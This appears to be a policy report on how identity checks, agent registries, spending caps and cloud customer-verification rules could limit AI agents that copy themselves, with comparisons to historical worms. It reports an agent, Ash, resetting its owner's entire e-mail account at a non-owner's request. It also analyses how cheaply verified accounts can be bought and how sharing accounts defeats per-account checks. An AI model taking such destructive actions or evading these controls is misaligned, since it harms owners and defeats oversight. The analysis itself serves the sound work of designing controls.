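CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters, are meant only to show that a human is present. They worked because software was bad at solving them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues judged in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that CAPTCHAs would not hold up against highly capable AI, and models have improved a great deal since then.

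With phone verification, a service texts a code to a number and asks the new user to type it in. Entering the code shows that somebody has access to the number, which is weak evidence of a distinct person. Google's *Verify your account* explains that the company limits how many accounts people can create with each number. It also suggests that a user who has reached the limit borrow a friend's or relative's number, so the limit doesn't cap how many accounts one person can create.

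Checking identity documents goes further because the service learns the customer's name and often matches a selfie to the document. The service can also compare new customers with existing ones to check whether someone has already signed up. Adler and colleagues object that this collects far more information than a service needs just to confirm that a person is there. They also warn that AI can increasingly produce images that pass such checks.

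The table shows what each check is meant to provide, including the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues recommend.

| Check | Human present | Human unique | Human identified | Human answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Yes | No | No | No |
| Phone verification | Indirectly | Weakly | Not by itself | No |
| Identity document | Yes | If the service compares customers | Yes | If law or contract makes her liable |
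| Personhood credential | When she enrols | Once per issuer | No | Partly, because a service can suspend her |

Ordinary sign-up checks still involved people in early 2026. In a laboratory experiment that February, described in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues encouraged OpenClaw agents to set up their own e-mail accounts, and the agents needed a lot of human help. More capable models may need less help.

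The same experiment shows that an account holder's identity can reveal little about who directed an agent. One researcher owned an agent called Ash, and another asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the e-mail about it. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mails, so after the second researcher had twice approved a reset of its whole e-mail account, it carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. Even a perfect identity check would have led an investigator to the owner, who had made none of these requests.

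### What a fake account costs

Sellers openly advertise phone-verified accounts, so researchers can measure how much verification costs someone who wants many accounts.

For their 2014 paper *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven sellers. Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand, and phone-verified accounts generally cost 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones. Within a month, Google had disabled 68% of the purchased accounts, so a buyer effectively paid about three times the listed price for each account that lasted.

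The full paper on this research, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), reports that market prices fell by 30% to 40%, then recovered after Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that abusers used most. A falling price can therefore be a sign that a company's check is failing.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has newer figures. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* study behind the index, tracked the price of a text-message verification each day in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives national averages for the year to July 2025. A fleet the size of OpenAI's would need 10,000 accounts to give each agent its own.

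| Country | Average price per verification | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

The cost rises in proportion to the number of accounts, assuming a large order doesn't change the price per account. It would be higher if buyers had to pay for failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers paid for every attempt at a 21% success rate, the American total would be about $12,400.

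None of these sums would deter someone who could afford to run the agents. Even the Japanese total is less than 1% of the $6.5 million that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would have cost at public prices. If each account could run a hundred agents, 100 accounts would be enough, and they would cost between $8 and $493. The study's co-author Jon Roozenbeek calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

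(These prices are for social media, shopping, gaming and similar platforms. AI companies may check their customers more carefully.)

But the Japanese price is about sixty times the Russian one, which suggests that public policy can affect the price. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. A high price in one country protects a service only if it matters where an account comes from. On WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the country in a phone number, verification averaged $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.10 on Instagram.

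A few dollars could also matter if the reproduction number is close to 1. If agents each earn $22 before they stop and spend all of it on successors that cost $20 to start, their reproduction number is 1.1. An extra 26 cents per successor lowers it only to 1.09, but an extra $4.93 lowers it to 0.88, and the population shrinks. If each agent earned $100, neither price would come close to stopping growth.

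### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, want people to be able to prove that they are human without revealing anything else about themselves. A person would enrol with an issuer, perhaps a government, using evidence that depends on the physical world, such as a passport or an in-person visit. The issuer would check that she doesn't already have one of its credentials, then give her a digital credential to keep on her own device.

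When a credential holder signs up for a service, her device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The proof shows that she has a valid credential and hasn't already used it there. The service identifies her by a pseudonym that works only on that service. The issuer can't see where she uses the credential, and two services can't match her pseudonyms even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

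The service can still count the accounts linked to each credential. It could allow three per credential, for instance, and stop a suspended person from coming back with the same credential. Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't get credentials of its own, because it can't pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography.

People could get one credential from each issuer, so they would be unique only within each issuer's records. Adler and colleagues accept this deliberately because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power. But it also multiplies the number of copies each adopter can run. If a service accepts five issuers, allows three accounts per credential, and lets each account run 100 agents, one person can run 1,500, so a limit on agents would have to count the agents themselves.

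People could also use the credentials to vouch for their agents. A marketplace could check that a real person has vouched for an agent and see when several agents belong to the same person, without learning who that person is. If the person ignored harm her agents caused, the marketplace could suspend her. But someone harmed by one of the agents could not sue her, because Adler and colleagues' credential doesn't identify her.

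A credential also doesn't show that the person is still in charge. She might sign up herself and then hand the account to an agent, which could be hard for the service to detect. She might also let someone else use the credential. Adler and colleagues would require credentials to expire or holders to authenticate again periodically, and they argue that one misused account does much less damage than thousands. That seems right for fake reviews, but less so for agents, because a single account may be enough to start a large fleet.

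### Identifiers for the agents themselves

Some proposals label the agent instead of checking the account holder. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would show when an AI agent was involved in an activity, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an identifier shows that an agent took part but not who is legally responsible for it.

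The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on both questions. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST launched the initiative on 17 February and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April. The initiative also aims to strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies and support open-source protocols for agents. Common standards would make it easier to recognise an agent and check its permissions, but none of these aims concerns how many agents anyone may run.

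In Estonia, an advisory board agreed in June to develop "AI ID codes" that show whom an agent is acting for and what it may do, according to the government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An owner could let an agent only view data, for example, or act within a financial limit. This would also be safer for owners, who would no longer have to give an assistant access to everything they can access themselves.

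*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. Blycha and colleagues find that no national digital identity scheme in force covers agents, although a draft law in Vietnam would extend electronic identity to software and link each program to its owner.

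### Registering every new agent

Blycha and colleagues published the most detailed registration proposal in November 2026. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register every agent and link it to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. The responsible person approves a set of rules written in both legal language and code. A program attached to the agent compares each proposed action with the rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it for a decision.

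Starting another agent is one of the actions that the program checks, whether the new agent is an identical copy or has a different job. The rules specify:

- whether the agent may start others, and for what purpose
- how many it may start, and how many generations may follow
- which models and computers the new agents may use
- how much they may spend, and when their permission expires.

If the rules allow the new agent, it gets its own entry in the register under the agent that created it. If the responsible person withdraws the original agent's authority, every agent descended from it loses authority too.

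Blycha and colleagues want people to settle these rules in advance because agents can replicate too fast for anyone to consider each copy. They compare the responsible person to an investor who sets buy and sell prices for shares beforehand. Each trade can still fairly be attributed to her, even if she is asleep when it happens.

Their proposal drops the requirement for a separate human decision about every copy. A person still approves the batch each copy belongs to, which is enough for the argument's first premise, that every copy traces to a human decision. But she decides before any of the copies exist and may not realise how many she is allowing. If she approves one agent, lets each agent start ten others, and allows three generations of descendants, she has approved 1,111 agents (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). A fourth generation would bring the total to 11,111.

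Rules written in advance can also miss problems. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online shop, with a limit on the value of each deal and a list of approved trading partners. The agent could obey both rules and still mislead customers. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose having another program judge less clear matters and refer difficult cases to the responsible person.

A growing group of agents could flood that person with requests. AULA would cap the rate of referrals for the whole group, and exceeding the cap would suspend further replication or reduce what the agents may do until she has caught up. Agents could not approve requests from agents they had created. This is a sensible way to handle an adopter who gets tired and selects "always allow", because growth stops when she can't keep up. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee she considers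 each request carefully.

The larger weakness is that registration covers only agents whose owners take part. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can't prevent someone from copying an open-weight model to hardware outside the system. Such a copy would lose access only to participating banks and other organisations that refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The proposal is also untested, and Blycha and colleagues plan to compare different versions of the controls in simulations.

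### Caps on numbers and spending

The example reaches 1,111 agents because each agent may start ten new ones, for up to three generations. The generation limit stops growth whatever the reproduction number, but the limit of ten doesn't by itself, because every new agent may start ten more. The total allowed by the two limits is easy to underestimate, so a cap on the whole group is simpler for the person approving it to understand.

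AULA would allow caps on group size. Blycha and colleagues give a good reason for such caps: no rule for a single agent measures what the group does together. For example, a cap of 400 agents would keep a group below the critical size of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's illustration.

The cap's effect also depends on whether it covers agents running now or all agents ever started. AULA would shut down agents that have finished their tasks. Under a cap on running agents, each shutdown makes room for a new one, so the group could continue indefinitely. A cap on the total number ever started would eventually stop the group, but would also interrupt a legitimate business that starts a new agent for every customer.

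Spending caps limit the number of agents indirectly, since every running agent needs computing power. At the Navier–Stokes rate of about $650 per agent, a budget of $5,000 pays for seven. If the cost fell by a factor of ten, the same budget would pay for 76, so the cap has to fall as computing gets cheaper. It also has to cover the whole group, because if each of the 1,111 agents could spend $100, together they could spend $111,100.

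Under AULA, legislators would set minimum requirements for each class of agent, and the organisation deploying the agents would choose its own replication policy within them. A company that wanted a million agents could write that number into its policy unless the law forbade it. AULA would make caps easier to enforce, but governments would still have to decide what the caps should be. They would also have to count all the agents that one company or person controls, because a company could otherwise avoid a cap by registering several groups.

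### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

Every stricter check excludes some people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find repeated checks difficult.

Adler and colleagues reply that issuers could accept evidence other than government documents, and that credentials might even give some people their first usable digital identity. They also suggest making credentials optional, so that they unlock extra features rather than the basic service. But an adoption requirement has to be compulsory to limit anything. Even a voluntary scheme might not stay voluntary in practice, since they expect people to distrust agents whose owners haven't verified them. Still, people without credentials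 would lose only the ability to run agents, which is a smaller loss than being shut out of the internet, though it will become more serious if people come to need agents for ordinary tasks.

Anonymity matters most to people who could be harmed if they were found. A personhood credential protects them better than an identity document because neither the issuer nor the service can trace what they do with it. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be afraid to speak even if the mathematics protects them, and that a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Websites could also still track people by other means.

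AULA offers weaker protection. Its public register would not show names, but the registrar would know them and disclose them when the law required it. This hides an owner's identity from other users and commercial rivals, but not from a government that can write its own disclosure law. Blycha and colleagues want the registrar to be independent of AI companies and to owe duties to a court or regulator, which helps only where courts and regulators are themselves independent.

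Issuers and large services would also gain power over their users. Somebody suspended for breaking a rule by accident would find the suspension as hard to get around as a spammer would. Some governments have restricted data collection by Worldcoin, a private scheme for proving personhood, though they later lifted some restrictions. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and a right for users to have their data deleted.

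Anonymity protects dissidents, but it also protects fraudsters from the people their agents have cheated, and no design can fully avoid this. One compromise would be to base the identity check on what the agent can do. A person could run a single agent on an anonymous credential, and would have to register under their own name only if the agent could start other agents or spend more than a set amount. Anonymous fraud would still be possible, but only as much as one agent with a small budget could commit.

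## Identity checks for renting computing power

Even an unregistered copy of an agent needs a computer, and if no suitable machine is already available, someone has to rent one. Know-your-customer checks at companies that rent out computing power could therefore reach copies that appear in no other register. The US government has been working on such a check since 2021, but it is aimed at foreign hackers and large AI developers, and a spreading agent may not closely resemble either.

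### From hackers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identities of their foreign customers. These providers rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose.

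The Department of Commerce opened the first round of comments that September with *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules*. It received 21 comments, some of which predicted that skilled attackers would get around identity checks.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for identity checks as a way to oversee AI. Under their proposal, the government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as technology changed, aiming to cover the riskiest development of frontier models (the most capable ones) while exempting other customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough expertise to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and other countries would need similar rules. They said the scheme would not address every risk from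 AI. Most spreading agents would fall below a threshold set high enough to exempt small customers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It directed Commerce to require reports when foreign customers used American cloud services to train large models that could help with hacking. It also extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers, which rent capacity from American companies and rent it out again. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024.

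### What the proposed rule would require

Each provider would write its own customer identification programme. It would collect every new customer's name, address, e-mail address, telephone number, method and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which they use the account. It would verify the identities of foreign customers only. If the customer were a company, the provider would also have to identify the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and verify the identities of any who were foreign.

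The Bureau of Industry and Security let providers choose how to verify customers, using documents, other evidence or both, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who each customer was. If verification failed, a provider could refuse to open the account or monitor it while trying again. The bureau also asked whether customers should be able to use an account before verification was complete. Early access matters a great deal for agents, because a copy that can start a successor within minutes could do so long before the provider had verified the customer.

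Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account. That would help investigators who arrive months after an agent has shut down, as the FBI does in Arbel and colleagues' story about the phone owner.

Resellers would have the same duties. If an American provider found evidence that a foreign reseller was neglecting its checks, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as American providers.

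Providers would also have to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of learning that it could produce a large model useful for hacking. The report would name the customer and give the run's dates, the estimated number of computing operations, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the model's weights. The bureau planned to set the technical threshold in later notices. Executive Order 14110 had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations.

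The Commerce Secretary could go further and restrict or ban accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a given country, but providers would have at least 180 days to comply. If unadopted copies had a reproduction number of 1.1 and a generation lasted a week, their number would grow nearly twelvefold in that time.

Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough programme for detecting and deterring abuse. Monitoring what customers do could therefore substitute for verifying who they are. For agents, monitoring may work better, because it can reveal that an account's use has changed after its owner passed the check.

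### Where the rule stands

As of December 2026, the rule still appears to be only a proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists the bureau's three most important planned actions, which concern AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud rule isn't on the list, so it was not a priority, but Commerce has not necessarily withdrawn it.

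Two less direct sources support this. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as not yet enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of Commerce's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list it among the completed or withdrawn rules. That summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission is weak evidence.

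Part of the proposal's legal basis is also gone. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The identity checks are based on Order 13984, which did not depend on the revoked order. Earlier that month, Biden had issued another order under the same national emergency, and the White House's message to Congress about it, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, cites Order 13984 as part of the existing framework.

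### Later rules and bills on chips

Since then, most activity has concerned who can buy advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which set conditions for exporting these chips around the world. The Department of Commerce has stopped enforcing the rule and plans to replace it, but the law firm Pillsbury considers it still legally in effect. A separate draft rule would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

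Some of these export rules require companies to know their customers, but the duties that the law firm Baker Botts describes fall on the factories that make and package chips. These duties are meant to stop chips from reaching forbidden buyers, and they don't reveal who is renting a server.

Congress has been negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the act would require ways to verify that exported chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations, such as location checks or inspections. Verifying a chip's location doesn't identify who is using it, so a stranger on another continent could still run agents on a chip in a permitted location.

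The Cloud Security Act comes closer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026 because export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but still let foreign customers rent access to them. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. Its sponsors hope legal clarity will encourage companies to do so. But a company would first have to notice something suspicious, and a few ordinary agents on a cheap server might not look suspicious.

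### Would the checks reach a spreading agent?

If the Commerce Department adopted the 2024 proposal unchanged, with the temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, the rule's effect would depend on what the customer rented and where the customer came from.

| What the customer rents | Identity check for a foreign customer | Identity check for an American customer | Training report |
|---|---|---|---|
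| A large GPU cluster | Yes | Not required | If a foreign customer trains a large enough model |
| One GPU | Yes | Not required | No |
| A cheap server that calls a commercial model | Yes for the server, apparently not for the model | Not required | No |

(GPUs are the chips that do most of the work of training and running AI models.)

Ten thousand GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would reach the threshold in about 116 days at full speed. Egan and Heim's scheme suits this case well because few customers can afford such a cluster, and a provider will probably know a good deal about any that can.

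But the reports cover training, and starting more copies of a finished model requires none. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were working on a mathematics problem. A foreign company that rented a cluster for a similar project would have to identify itself, but not report how many agents it was running. A government that wanted to know about large populations of agents would need a separate threshold for running models. It could base the threshold on computing power, though the number of agents a given amount can support changes with every new model.

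A single GPU of the same kind would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so the training report is irrelevant. But it can still run a capable model. With 80 gigabytes of memory, it could hold an open-weight model of 120 billion parameters at four bits per parameter, with 20 gigabytes to spare. Kimi K3 wouldn't fit, since its weights alone would fill twenty such GPUs.

A foreign customer would pass one identity check and could then run as many agents as the rented GPU could handle. If she rented a second GPU on the same account, nobody would have to check her again. As with other identity checks on accounts, one check can cover many copies, but here the hardware roughly limits the number per account until the customer rents more.

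An American customer would have to give a name and address, but the provider wouldn't have to verify them. That may be reasonable in a rule against foreign hackers, but it makes little sense for agents, because a copy that an American starts by accident can spread as easily as one started abroad.

The rule covers even a small server that costs perhaps $5 a month. The Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly included virtual private servers, which are small shares of a larger machine, as well as free trials. It also rejected an exemption for small providers, on the grounds that attackers could use them to reach everyone else. A foreign customer who rented a server to run OpenClaw would therefore need to pass an identity check.

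The company that supplies the model seems to fall outside the rule. The definition requires that customers be able to run their own software on the provider's machines, but this company's customers only send text and get text back. Yet the company can notice what an agent is doing more easily than the server's owner can, because it processes everything the agent reads and writes. A rule meant to limit the spread of agents would have to cover access to models as well as servers.

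The rule also wouldn't cover people who run an agent on a laptop at home, as many OpenClaw users do. They don't rent a server, so no provider would check their identity.

### What a check would cost

The bureau estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, or nearly eight months' rent for a $5-a-month server. If providers passed that cost on, it could slow growth more than the price of phone verification does. The agents described earlier each earn $22 and spend it on successors that cost $20 to start. If every successor needed a new account, the extra $39 would cut the agents' reproduction number from 1.1 to 0.37.

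Sharing accounts would undo most of this. With 20 copies on each account, the check adds just under $2 per copy and the reproduction number returns to 1, and with 100 copies it is 1.08. A fee for each account can therefore slow growth only if providers also limit the number of agents on each account, and the proposal contains no such limit.

The bureau estimated that the rule would cost a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. It assumed 20 companies with 100 new foreign accounts each for the low estimate, and 1,837 companies with 1,000 each for the high one.

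The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, cloud providers and similar companies, called these estimates far too low. One of its members estimated that setting up a programme would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million. The bureau had allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440. That figure covers planning the programme but apparently not rebuilding a sign-up system to handle identity documents, so the coalition's criticism seems right.

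### The comparison with banks

The Commerce Department defended the proposal partly by noting that other industries already check their customers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said such requirements help companies identify risks including fraud, theft and the facilitation of terrorism. The coalition used banks, the obvious comparison, to argue against the proposal.

In a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells identity-check software to banks, banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review and taking 31 to 210 days to finish it. If cloud checks cost even $500 each, the 1.8 million checks a year in the bureau's high estimate would cost about $920 million instead of $72 million.

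But those figures probably describe reviews of companies with complicated ownership, not of ordinary customers. In the same survey, 97% of banks had teams of 500 to 3,000 people for this work, and most banks carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, which is at most eight per employee. A bank can't spend that long on everyone who opens a current account. Twenty minutes may be realistic for one person renting one server but far too little for a company with owners in three countries.

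Fenergo's figures measure what the checks cost but not how much crime they prevent, and Fenergo profits when banks find the work burdensome. The figures therefore can't show whether similar checks would be worth their cost for cloud companies.

Identity checks at banks also have advantages that a cloud check would lack. Besides identifying its customers, a bank sees every payment they make and must report suspicious ones. Banks check domestic customers as well as foreign ones. It is also hard to move large sums without a bank, whereas someone who can't rent an American server can rent a foreign one or use a computer at home.

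The US Treasury proposed customer identification rules in July for issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens that hold a steady value against a currency), according to Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). Treasury also plans to finalise a narrower version of the rule on reporting who owns companies. The stablecoin rules could matter for agents because a copy that rents its own server needs a way to pay. A check on payments could cover customers of many cloud companies at once, including foreign companies. But it would miss copies running on free trials, and it would identify whoever holds the money, who may not have started the agent.

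### Breadth, privacy and evidence

The coalition's broadest complaint was that almost any internet service might count as infrastructure, even one used to start a blog or create an online folder for family photos. These examples seem unlikely to qualify, because the definition requires that customers can run software of their choosing. But the bureau added to the confusion by saying that the rule would cover proxy services and content delivery networks, which pass on or store web traffic. The coalition argued that these don't let customers run their own software in any meaningful way.

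The coalition also doubted that providers could limit verification to foreigners, because a provider can't be sure that a customer who claims to live in Ohio really does without checking. Mistakes could lead to large fines and possibly criminal penalties, so cautious companies would probably verify everybody. That would partly close the gap for American customers in the three cases above, but it would harm privacy much more than the bureau acknowledged.

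People living under repressive governments could suffer most. Nearly all of them are foreign customers, and many rely on private connections or foreign file storage to stay anonymous. To protect privacy, the bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, required providers to restrict access to the records, and asked whether privacy-protecting technology could verify the same information. But providers would still hold names and addresses, which could leak. A personhood credential would avoid this, but it would not meet the proposal's minimum requirements as written.

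Tighter American checks could also send customers abroad. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule could make foreign users suspect US government interference and trust American providers less. The more important problem for limiting agents is that a copy works just as well on a server in a country with no checks. Egan and Heim recognise this in calling for international agreement, but an agreement limited to very large customers would be easier to reach than one covering every cheap server.

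Both the coalition and ITIF complained about the lack of evidence that the checks would work. The bureau conceded that it couldn't calculate how many attacks targeted the industry or put a value on the rule's benefits. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already concluded in September 2023 that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers, according to The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*. The committee's members come largely from companies that such rules would affect, but their conclusion is plausible for skilled human attackers, who are practiced at hiding their identities. It's unclear whether an agent with no human help would be able to hide its identity as well.

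The coalition preferred active monitoring. It noted that providers already compare an account's activity with its past use, and argued that collecting documents would take money away from this work. But it said that providers can't see what their customers run, and so couldn't know who was training a large model. Both claims can be true because a provider can notice a sudden jump in traffic without seeing the software behind it. But they suggest that monitoring would more easily catch an agent that attacks other computers than one that quietly starts copies of itself.

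Attackers can also open accounts, use them and abandon them before anybody investigates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* recommends that providers form a consortium to deal with this. The proposed rule would count membership in such a group in favour of a provider seeking an exemption. If providers shared warnings, an agent that lost its server at one company would have more difficulty starting again at another, even if neither company knew who had launched it.

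## Worms and botnets that needed no one's consent

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, often to build a botnet. It runs on other people's computers without their permission, so it doesn't need to rent a server or pass an identity check. Worms have spread this way since at least 1988, so the premise that every important route requires a human decision is false for ordinary software. The best-studied outbreaks all eventually stopped growing, but the need for consent played almost no part in stopping them.

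### Five outbreaks

On 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris released a 99-line program onto the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) reports that the worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours, perhaps a tenth of the little more than 60,000 then online. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, although Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes disruption that lasted many days. The worm did no permanent damage, but GAO found that a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

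Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version spread slowly because of a design flaw. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that a corrected version infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July. It stopped at midnight because its author had programmed it to. It started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 internet addresses by the end of that day.

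Many of the infected machines went offline every evening, which is odd for web servers. Moore and colleagues suspect they were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. If so, these people had knowingly adopted neither the worm nor the web server that let it in.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for network capacity. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Infected machines were easy to clean, since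 administrators could restart the server and patch it, according to an expert quoted by IT World Canada.

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and lasted far longer. Within a few months, a group of companies and researchers had taken over most of the web addresses where infected machines looked for instructions. But the worm could spread without instructions, and it kept growing until around the end of 2010. In early 2011 it was still on more than five million computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked it in 62 countries and found that the number of infected machines then fell by 37% a year in the median country, a rate that halves the number about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after the takeover, although its creators had abandoned it long before.

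Mirai began spreading in August 2016 among cameras, video recorders, home routers and similar devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that it infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, jumped to a peak of 600,000 in late November when a new variant reached more routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Restarting a device removed the infection, but the device could be infected again.

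### Speed with and without a person

We can use doubling times to compare these worms with programs that need a person at every step. Nobody seems to have measured a doubling time for Melissa or ILOVEYOU, the e-mail worms that needed a click, but we can roughly estimate one from their totals. Growing from one computer to 100,000 takes about 17 doublings. Melissa grew that much between a Friday and the following Monday, so it doubled on average about every four hours. The same calculation works for ILOVEYOU and for OpenClaw, using the scans that counted its installations.

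| Program | Did each new machine need a person to act? | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, late January 2026 | Yes | A day and a half |
| Melissa | Yes | 4 hours |
| ILOVEYOU | Yes | Under 2 hours |
| Mirai | No | 75 minutes |
| Code Red | No | 37 minutes |
| Blaster | No | 9 minutes |
| Slammer | No | 8.5 seconds |

The estimate for ILOVEYOU is especially rough, because it rests on reports of "affected" hosts, some of which may not have been infected. Even so, ILOVEYOU probably didn't spread much more slowly than Mirai, even though it needed people to click and Mirai didn't. Millions of people can open their e-mail at the same time, and Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the limited bandwidth and computing power of the devices Mirai infected may have slowed its spread.

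The human step matters much more when the comparison is with Slammer. At its initial pace, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. People who notice an outbreak that doubles every four hours still have time to act before most of the spread happens. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could have limited Slammer's infections.

### What stopped the growth

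Each worm could infect only machines with a weakness it could exploit. As it infected these machines, more of its attempts reached ones that were already infected or immune, so its growth would have slowed even if nobody had tried to stop it. Conficker tended to peak earliest in the countries where it had grown fastest. Asghari and colleagues take this as a sign that it ran out of vulnerable machines sooner there, rather than of better cleanup.

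Patching reduces the number of vulnerable machines. Microsoft had published fixes before Code Red, Slammer and Conficker appeared, but many people hadn't installed them. A third of machines still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009. After Code Red's first outbreak, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and a predicted second outbreak on 1 August. The patched share of previously infected machines rose from 32% to 64% only when the worm returned.

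Patching half the vulnerable machines isn't nearly enough to stop a fast worm. Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes would imply a reproduction number of about 28 if machines had stayed infected for a day on average. Patching half the vulnerable machines would cut that to 14, and getting it below 1 would require patching more than 96% of them. If the reproduction number were 1.5, patching slightly more than a third would be enough.

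Malware also competes for machines. Mirai shut down rival malware on the devices it took over. Its source code became public at the end of September 2016, and other people soon launched their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 clusters of control servers, and by mid-October newer versions had overtaken the original. But competition limited each version more than it limited the total number of infections, which peaked two months after the code came out.

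Internet providers probably did more to shrink Mirai. Three telecom companies' networks, in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil or its neighbours, lost between 80% and 98.5% of their infected devices between September and February. These losses made up about 30% of the decrease across all networks, which suggests that at least some providers intervened. They didn't need to find the attackers or get every camera's owner to act.

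Seizing control of a botnet stops its owners from using it, which can prevent much harm, but it doesn't clean the machines. Conficker's opponents had to block a long list of web addresses every day. They made two mistakes in March 2009, and the attackers regained part of the botnet. In April the attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. Several countries later set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker declined. Infected machines seem to have disappeared even more slowly than people replaced Windows XP computers.

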